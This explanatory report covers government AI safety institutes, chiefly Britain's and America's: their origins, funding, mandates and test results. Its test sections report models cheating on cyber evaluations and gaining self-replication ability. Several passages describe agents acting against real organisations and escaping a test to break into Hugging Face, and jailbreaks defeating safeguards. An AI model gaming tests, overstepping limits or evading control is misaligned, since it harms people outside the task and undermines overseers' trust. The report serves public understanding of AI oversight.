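# Government AI safety institutes: how the British model spread to Australia and other countries

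## What an AI safety institute is and how governments copy one another

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for risks. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, Japan followed in February 2024, and by the end of 2025 Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia had founded or announced one. Their names differ, and some have changed. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. Most test AI models and advise on the results, and few can order a company to do anything.

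Many governments set up similar AI safety institutes in quick succession. Britain may have invented a model that the others copied, as is usually said, or the governments may have run into the same problem at the same time and responded in similar ways. Telling these explanations apart requires a fairly exact definition of an institute and some theory of how policies spread between governments.

### Frontier models and evaluations

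A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can write computer code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, whereas an older system might only recognise faces. The most capable level rises over time, so a frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026. Governments officially adopted the term in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They identified deliberate misuse and loss of control as the main dangers, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They were worried partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

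An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers write a set of tasks, run the model on them and score the results against an answer key or an expert's judgement. In a cyber evaluation, they might give the model a practice computer network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. In a safeguard test, they take a request that the model should refuse and look for a wording that gets past the refusal (a "jailbreak"). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists four areas that the UK institute had tested by May 2024: help with cyber-attacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously as an "agent", and resistance to jailbreaks.

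AI companies and a few non-profit research groups were already running tests of this kind. Araujo and colleagues date the take-off of these safety evaluations to late 2022 and early 2023. This arrangement was a problem for governments because developers chose the tests, ran them and reported the results on products they wanted to sell, while the non-profits could not keep up with the industry's pace. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that AI firms could not "mark their own homework". A state body also has advantages over an outside research group. Other agencies may share sensitive information with it, and a company that refuses it access must consider that the government could legislate. Araujo and colleagues think the prospect of legislation probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models.

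Government institutes' access to AI models is mostly voluntary, so developers can refuse or withdraw it. No British law required evaluations as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Even a mandatory evaluation could fail if a model can conceal its abilities from testers. According to Araujo and colleagues, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also objected in 2024 that developers can game benchmarks and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people actually use it.

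### The first wave and its functions

Araujo and colleagues gave the institutes their standard definition. They treated the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" and found that all three were governmental, technical and focused on the safety of advanced AI. The UK institute was directly within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the US institute was in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Japanese institute was in the Information-technology Promotion Agency. "Technical" described the staff as well as the work, since the British and American institutes hired well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Irving in London and Paul Christiano in the United States.

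None of the institutes in the study had charge of everything its government did about AI, and none had regulatory powers. The three authors count the lack of regulatory powers as a strength, because it kept the institutes small and quick and spared them some political fights.

The definition is based on three bodies that were less than a year old and had all grown out of the same British-led process, and it was presented as a simplified snapshot. Mandates have changed since then. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate in 15 months. Still, researchers have kept using the definition, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats it almost unchanged. It works well enough for measuring how far later institutes depart from the early ones.

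Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' activities into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. Research includes designing new tests, as well as projects such as the UK institute's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this classification, developing a standard means working out good practice and writing it down, as the US institute did in a 2024 draft on managing the risk of misuse. Few institutes planned to go further and set standards, which means turning such guidance into working rules, often enforceable ones. Cooperation covers agreements with companies and other governments, including the international network of institutes that leaders announced in Seoul in May 2024.

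Institutes that are all tasked with "evaluations" can do very different work. One may invent tests while another studies the results. By October 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had detailed plans. The Japanese institute intended to draw on tests that others had built, and had announced that it would do no research and development itself.

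*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) objects that the institutes, with average budgets of about $10 million and a few dozen staff each, cover the dangers of the most advanced models but leave out the AI systems already in use across the Global South. Araujo and colleagues had earlier suggested that a second wave of institutes, with more emphasis on innovation and benefits, might appeal to developing countries. They pointed to India, where the debate centred on health, education and agriculture. A government with those priorities has good reason to alter the British design even if it likes the idea of an institute.

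### Regulators, standards bodies and university centres

A regulator has legal power to set or enforce rules and to penalise breaches. The European Union's AI Office is the clearest example in AI. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models itself, and fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The UK institute can do none of this on its own authority. The AI Office still overlaps with the safety institutes, because it has an AI safety unit and represents the EU among them.

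People disagree about whether one body should both test AI systems and regulate them. Those who favour separation argue that companies cooperate more readily with testers who cannot punish them. Critics reply that a friendly, voluntary relationship may weaken support for real regulation and may lead to regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Araujo and colleagues lean towards separation in most countries, though they concede that rules written by the people who run the tests could be technically sounder.

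Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are slow to publish technical rules because they have to consult widely. An AI safety institute can speed up the process by supplying tested methods and specialist staff. Some governments keep standards work separate from their institute's work. In Britain, the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, took on AI standards, whereas the US institute was set up inside an agency whose main work is measurement and standards.

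University centres do research without a government mandate to test frontier models. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore was one from 2022 until May 2024, when the government designated it as the country's AI safety institute. The designation gave the centre a public role and a place among the other institutes. Araujo and colleagues could not establish in 2024 whether it also changed the centre's daily work, so the title alone is weak evidence that a country has adopted the British model.

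### How policies travel

Political scientists have studied this sort of borrowing for decades. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) describes policy transfer as a process in which people use knowledge about the policies, institutions or ideas of one political setting to develop those of another. *An Integrated Approach to Policy Transfer and Diffusion* (Newmark, 2002) separates transfer, which needs conscious use of outside knowledge, from diffusion, a broader term that can also cover countries adopting similar policies because they are modernising in similar ways.

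Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) use "diffusion" more strictly in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a set of studies on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy. They say it occurs only when earlier choices abroad systematically affect a government's decision. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that evidence has to overturn, is that each government decided independently. They then describe four ways one country's choice can affect another's, each of which should leave different evidence.

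Learning means that evidence from abroad changes officials' beliefs. If governments are learning, they should adopt a policy after it has done measurably well in another country. The early spread of AI safety institutes fits this pattern poorly. When ten countries and the EU backed the Network in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK institute was six months old and had published its update on evaluations only the day before, so there was little success to measure. Officials could still learn how to set up such a body, and Simmons and colleagues allow for this kind of limited learning, in which governments draw on whichever examples their contacts show them.

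In emulation, a government adopts a policy, with or without proof that it works, because experts have come to regard it as what a responsible state does or because countries it sees as its peers already have it. Evidence of emulation would be adoption that follows professional networks, shared language or shared culture after accounting for other explanations. Another sign is that governments formally adopt a policy but do little to carry it out. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of international labour treaties, in which many countries ratified guarantees of welfare rights but only the developed ones then spent more on welfare. An AI safety institute with the right name and a seat at international meetings but hardly any testers would be a similar case.

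Competition leads a government to copy its economic rivals when it fears losing investment or exports to them, so a policy should spread among countries that compete for the same business. Developing countries, for instance, became much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest competitors had done so. The competitive benefit of an AI safety institute is less clear, because it cannot cut a company's taxes or loosen the rules. Ministers might still hope that an institute would attract AI firms or give them a say over future standards. Evidence of competition would be officials naming a rival's institute as a reason to have their own.

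Outside pressure, which Simmons and colleagues call coercion, requires the most specific proof: who applied the pressure, that they wanted this particular policy, and how they applied it, such as through a condition on a loan. Pressure can also be softer, as when a powerful country's arrangement becomes the obvious one to join, or when that country controls expertise that others need. In 2024 the British and American institutes had the best access to frontier models, and Araujo and colleagues doubted that the EU or Canada would do leading evaluation work except in partnership with them. That may have given other governments a reason to build something their partners would recognise, even without a threat.

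These mechanisms overlap, as Simmons and colleagues admit, and very similar institutions can spread by different routes. *Understanding ripple effects* (Bennett, 1997) traced the spread of three innovations in holding officials to account. Governments drew lessons from abroad when they created ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints. They used foreign evidence mainly to justify freedom of information laws, while data protection law spread through harmonisation by international organisations. Bennett concluded that big government and liberal democratic values were necessary for all three innovations, but were not enough to explain which countries adopted which.

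### A test for copying

Benson and Jordan (2011), in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?*, warn that the concept of policy transfer has stretched so far that almost any movement of knowledge could count. A usable test has to be narrower and establish, for each institute, which features match the British original, which ones the government changed, and whether any evidence points to a British source. Five features are specific enough to compare.

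| Feature | The UK institute, 2023–24 | What would count as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | A title built on standards, innovation or trust |
| Tasks | Evaluations above all, with research and international cooperation | Guidelines or coordination in place of hands-on testing |
| Staffing | Dozens of technical researchers, some from industry | Mainly civil servants, or academics on loan |
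| Tools | Inspect, its own open-source testing software | Local or American software, or no testing software |
| Legal position | Part of a ministry, with voluntary access and no regulatory powers | Powers in law, or a home outside government |

The political scientist Richard Rose devised a scale of how much governments borrow from one another, which Newmark sets out. At one end is copying, where a government takes a programme more or less intact. Next comes adoption with adjustments for local circumstances, which Rose calls "emulation", though this is different from the mechanism of that name. A hybrid combines elements from two places, and a synthesis combines elements from three or more. At the other end, a foreign programme only inspires something new. Changes need explaining as much as similarities do. Benson and Jordan list earlier decisions, existing institutions and shortages of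 money or staff among the usual constraints on borrowing.

Proving where a policy came from is the hardest part of identifying policy transfer, and Newmark counts it among the main weaknesses of research on the subject. One of Newmark's examples, Britain's borrowing of American welfare-to-work policy, has good evidence. Officials from several British agencies had travelled to the United States to study the schemes, and members of parliament brought up a BBC documentary about them in debate. For an AI safety institute, similar evidence would be a minister who names the British body as the model, a British adviser who worked on the design, or British software in daily use. An agreement with London may help to explain an institute's design if it came before the government settled that design, but an agreement signed after the institute opened shows only that the two institutes cooperate.

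Similar timing is the weakest evidence of copying. Every government faced the same rapid progress in AI in 2023 and 2024, which could have led them to similar decisions independently. The summits also brought the announcements closer together, because governments like to have something to announce at them. A government can also borrow from more than one source. Japan's institute has the British name, but it mapped Japan's AI guidelines for business onto a risk framework from NIST, the American agency. On Rose's scale, that makes it look more like a hybrid than a copy.

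## The United Kingdom's institute, the original

### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed an initial £100 million to a team of experts called the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Besides safety, ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in large AI models and to use such models widely. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly criticised the race to build ever more powerful AI, became chair in June, and the team then concentrated on risk.

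According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. But the meeting took place in May, a month after the government had announced the Taskforce and its funding. It may well have drawn Sunak's attention to the dangers of the most advanced models, but Britain had already decided to have a state AI team.

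Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. This agreement was not legally binding, but it probably helped the institute more than the declaration did, because staff could now cite a public promise when they asked a company for its model.

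The institute took over the Taskforce's staff, work and chair, so it started with researchers, money and the prime minister's attention. A government that copied only the name would lack these advantages. The summit also led the institute to coordinate the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This work has little to do with testing. The institute published an interim version of the report in May 2024.

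### A start-up inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it designed itself "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it had no legal existence of its own. Ministers could give it money or new tasks quickly, and could change its name and remit without a vote in Parliament. Being inside government also made it easier to work with the security services. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

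The institute resembles a start-up mostly in whom it hires. It wanted staff who could have worked for the companies whose models it tests, and many had. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the developers. Its job advertisements have offered technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", together worth up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for a leading AI company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. They cite the Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service appointments, on its support for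 urgent and specialist recruitment.

This kind of hiring is hard to copy. A country without a large AI industry has fewer qualified people to hire, and a ministry with rigid pay scales may be unable to attract them. Hiring this way also weakens the institute's independence, since testers may have worked with the people whose products they examine, or may hope to do so later.

Access to models has been voluntary from the start. Developers let the institute test a model, often before release, and decide what to do about the weaknesses it reports. Pre-deployment testing had begun by February 2024, and by the end of that year the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute says its close work with companies also gives it privileged access to how they develop their models.

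The institute publishes much of its research and gives away software, including its testing framework, Inspect. It also pays others to do research. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the wider society in which people use AI, and it named 20 recipients the following April. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 projects and total funding of £27 million, some of it from partners.

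### Staff and money

The institute took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 members by May 2024. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put the technical staff at more than 100. The government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body.

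The budget is harder to follow because ministers have announced sums that cover different periods and sometimes different organisations. The figures for autumn 2026 come from Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| When | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for the Taskforce, including work on British AI capability |
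| Per financial year, as stated in mid-2026 | £66 million | The institute's own funding |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | The institute's part of DSIT's research and development budget, after the 2025 spending review |
| Autumn 2026 Budget | £120 million | The institute's part of a package of AI spending |
| Autumn 2026 Budget | £500 million | Testing of frontier AI, together with cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |

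The 2025 spending review gave the institute an average of £60 million a year over four years. This is slightly below the £66 million that the institute gives as its annual funding, and inflation will reduce its value further. The two figures may not count exactly the same costs, but they suggest that the government planned to keep the institute at about its existing size. The £120 million in the 2026 Budget is a much clearer sign of expansion, because it equals half of the four-year settlement. The £500 million is not an institute budget, and may already include the £120 million.

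The institute also has priority access to publicly funded national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which other researchers use too. This may be one of the more expensive parts of the institute for another country to copy, because running large evaluations takes a lot of computing power.

### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by March 2026, according to DSIT. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of this work. The report gives average trends across models and does not rank companies' products.

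According to the technology news site Digit's summary of the findings, models could complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. They also outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the length of some tasks that a model could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

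Other tests measure abilities that a model would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto another computer. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests measure ability under controlled conditions, so these results do not mean that a model would succeed 60% of the time outside the laboratory, or that it would try.

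The results on safeguards are more mixed. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another, though the two came out only six months apart. This is good evidence that companies can make misuse much harder when they try. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and protection varied widely between models.

The cyber figures went out of date within months. By April 2026 the government was telling businesses that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, Quinn reported for Digit. The institute had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did markedly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations.

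The apparent growth of capability depends partly on how testers measure it. Standard evaluations limit how much computing power a model can use on a task. In 2026 the institute raised this limit and found that doing so changed the models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make scores misleading. The direction of the trend is well supported, but a doubling time of four or eight months is less certain than it may appear.

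A more serious testing failure occurred in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its testing systems, though it said in an update that some of this work remained. In October it published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attempted to attack a real software supply chain. Tests for dangerous behaviour will sometimes produce it, so any government setting up an institute needs secure facilities as well as good test questions.

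Outsiders can't easily judge whether all this has made AI safer, because companies rarely publish enough detail to show how much a given fix mattered. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department that ran the institute, said in a parliamentary answer of March 2026 that the institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The effect on other governments is easier to see. After the Mythos test, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Officials abroad could now judge the British model on its results, few of which had existed when most of the other institutes opened.

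### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to focus on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

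The change narrowed the remit that Sunak's government had promised in November 2023, which covered every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the new remit explicitly excluded bias, which already affects people when employers or public services use AI to make decisions about them. The new name came three days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and some critics saw it as a gesture to the Trump administration.

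Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and its publications mostly support this. Bias had been a small part of its output even before the announcement, and was not among the four areas it had tested by May 2024. Afterwards, the institute continued to research loss of control. It also continued to do a good deal of work that few people would call security, including studies of how well chatbots inform voters, how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter, and whether AI makes office workers more productive. It still lists human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas.

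The institute did take up new work on crime after its name changed. In 2025 it published on how AI might enable future crimes and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and in 2026 it produced a way of measuring how far models help with fraud. The critics were right that one subject had gone, but the change seems to have affected mostly secondary work, and the main testing programme stayed much the same.

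### Closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and announced the end of DSIT on 21 July as part of a reorganisation of government. The institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under Narayan, who became minister for AI with the right to attend Cabinet. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

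The move changed the institute's host body but not its legal position. It put the institute closer to the person who can act on its warnings, but also further under that person's control. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports had earlier indicated that ministers planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have had more independence from them.

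The leadership changed too. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was director by early September and shared the post with Nate Burnikell by November. At the end of September, Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute, stepped back from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason.

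Members of Parliament had some trouble arranging a meeting with the new management. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July but nobody had confirmed one until that week. The institute gave evidence in public in October, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. A research unit inside the prime minister's office can work quickly and discreetly, but Parliament has fewer ways to check its work than it would have with a body created by law.

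On 29 November the two directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI could outpace human control. He asked them to publish the four-page letter, and they did so the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its central passages. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

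This is expert judgement, and the directors were open about their doubts, but it had an immediate effect. The institute cannot order anyone to act, so it has to persuade, and in this case it persuaded the prime minister. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

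Burnham's response also widened the institute's job. The Prime Minister's Office said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham was opening its expertise to other countries. In 2024 the institute had mainly tested models and studied how to test them. It had already begun to do more in October 2026, when it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. Other governments copying the UK institute are now copying one with a wider role than the one that opened at Bletchley.

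### Is voluntary access enough?

British ministers have come close to giving the institute a basis in law, but then moved away from the idea. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. After winning the election, Labour told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By July 2025 the emphasis had shifted to existing regulators. Asked about statutory powers for the institute, the junior minister Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that these regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

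Doubts about voluntary access arose soon after the institute was founded. According to Wired-Gov, a committee of MPs raised concern in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs saw this as a breach of the agreement made at Bletchley and wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

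Access then improved without legislation. By March 2026 the institute had agreements with the major frontier developers. But in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to hold back new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping private testing firms become trusted providers and researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents do.

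*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work invaluable. But it says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents by companies, or action when the government and a developer disagree about a model's safety. It lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a release.

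Ministers defend the voluntary system on practical grounds. Narayan argued in March 2026 that close collaboration allows companies and the institute to share information and reduce risks. A company that cooperates willingly may show testers more than a statute could list. At the Labour Party conference in late September, he gave a different reason for having no new law. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he said copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, that the country lacked the infrastructure for superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that this overstated English law. Breach of copyright usually exposes a developer to a civil claim, not a ban. Narayan's argument also concerns building models in Britain, while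 the institute mostly tests models built elsewhere.

That last fact is also a problem for the other side. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, which might work against a company that prefers not to cooperate. It would have helped much less in September 2026, when the pressure came from the company's own government. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might have delayed its British release, leaving the institute with no model to test. A British law would also be hard to apply to a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California.

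The case for legislation is stronger for what happens outside testing. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Narayan, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The institute may learn of an incident like this only if the company chooses to report it, and it has no way to stop the release of a model in which it finds a serious danger. More skill or better relations with companies would not solve either problem.

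A government could give those powers to a separate regulator and leave the institute as a tester, which would protect most of the trust its access depends on. A minister who rules out a bill also gives up the leverage of possible legislation. Narayan (2026) had not quite ruled one out, telling MPs in a letter of 23 September, days before the party conference, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two months later, when Burnham answered the institute's warning, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models, but they remained free to decline.

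## The United States institute and its change of purpose

The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit and six days after Sunak had announced Britain's. Six days is too short a time to design a government body, so the Americans can hardly have copied the whole British institute, though they may well have copied its name.

### A parallel creation

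On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, directing the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for safe AI and develop ways of testing what models can do, especially in cybersecurity and biology. He also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, set up a safety institute to do much of the work, although the order had not mentioned one.

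The American institute developed mostly from existing American policy rather than as a copy of the British one. NIST had published its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, three months before Britain funded its taskforce. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. The two governments were in close contact before the summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in a speech in London. British influence on the institute's name and timing is therefore plausible, but its tasks and host body came from decisions the US government had already made.

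Britain built a new team, while the United States set up its institute within an old measurement agency that usually consults industry at length before writing guidance. This gave the US institute technical credibility and an established way of working with companies, but also a tight budget and some distance from the president.

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the order had not created it. But Congress had not established it by statute either, so a commerce secretary could rename it and give it new tasks just by announcing the changes.

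### A small budget and a large consortium

The institute's first budget was $10 million, which Senate leaders announced in March 2024. Britain had given its taskforce £100 million. NIST was already short of money, and when the Biden administration asked for more, congressional appropriators made cuts instead.

The budget has not grown since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and calls the American body "tiny". OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. Developers have an interest in a competent federal tester, particularly if the alternative is a slow one.

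NIST made up for some of this with partners. In February 2024 the government formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations around the institute, including Anthropic and Microsoft, to help develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI. Standards agencies normally work this way, and the UK institute had nothing of that size. A consortium supplies expertise cheaply, but it cannot replace staff who run confidential tests, and many of its members sell the AI products that the guidelines would cover. By 2026 NIST was describing a consortium with six task groups, focused on "AI innovation and adoption".

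The institute has struggled to keep a director. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, became the first in February 2024 and left a year later. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired that person within days, according to ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

### The agreement with Britain and the joint tests

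Companies also wanted the two institutes to work together. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common testing rules before handing over their models.

The two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April, agreeing to align their scientific methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum was not legally binding, and it could not give either institute access to a company's unreleased model. The US institute had to arrange that itself, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

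The institutes then jointly tested two models before deployment. They tested the first, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, then compared the model with earlier ones to see whether it could do anything new. They published their findings in November 2024. In December they published findings on the second model, OpenAI's o1, which they had tested in every area except safeguards.

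To test cyber skills, the American testers used public hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the best earlier model, at 35%. On 40 such challenges o1 reached 45%, and it solved three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. This is only limited evidence of an advance, because ten percentage points on a set of 40 is just four challenges. The institutes also warned that their time and resources had been limited and that their results were preliminary.

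The safeguards result was clearer. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that American testers tried on Claude worked, and the model gave answers its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. They passed their findings to the developers before release, though the published reports include little about what the companies then changed.

These tests remain the best evidence that the UK and US institutes could work as near equals, each with its own methods and access. The two institutes kept cooperating after the change of president. NIST lists another joint exercise they ran after both had dropped "safety" from their names.

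### From "Safety" to "Standards and Innovation"

The Trump administration kept the institute away from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety. Many people expected worse, but at the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials were about to announce a new name that still included "safety". An early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, including its international work.

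On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had described the institute as a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it". The institute had never had regulatory powers, so Lutnick's complaint was really about the previous administration's policy.

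MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the renamed institute as continuing its core mission. NIST (2025) confirmed that the institute would stay inside the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact for testing. The tasks listed on the institute's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely match those from June 2025, and much of the list would have been familiar in 2024. The institute still writes voluntary guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks to national security.

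The institute's evaluations now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Britain had announced a similar narrowing four months earlier, but there is no good evidence that one government copied the other. Both were responding to the same political shift, and a focus on weapons and hacking is easier to defend to a sceptical minister than a focus on bias.

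Two other tasks have no close British equivalent. The US institute assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries, including possible backdoors and foreign influence. It also represents American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards. The British institute tests models partly to help governments agree on the dangers. The US institute has to do that while also promoting one country's commercial interests, which may make other governments wary of its advice.

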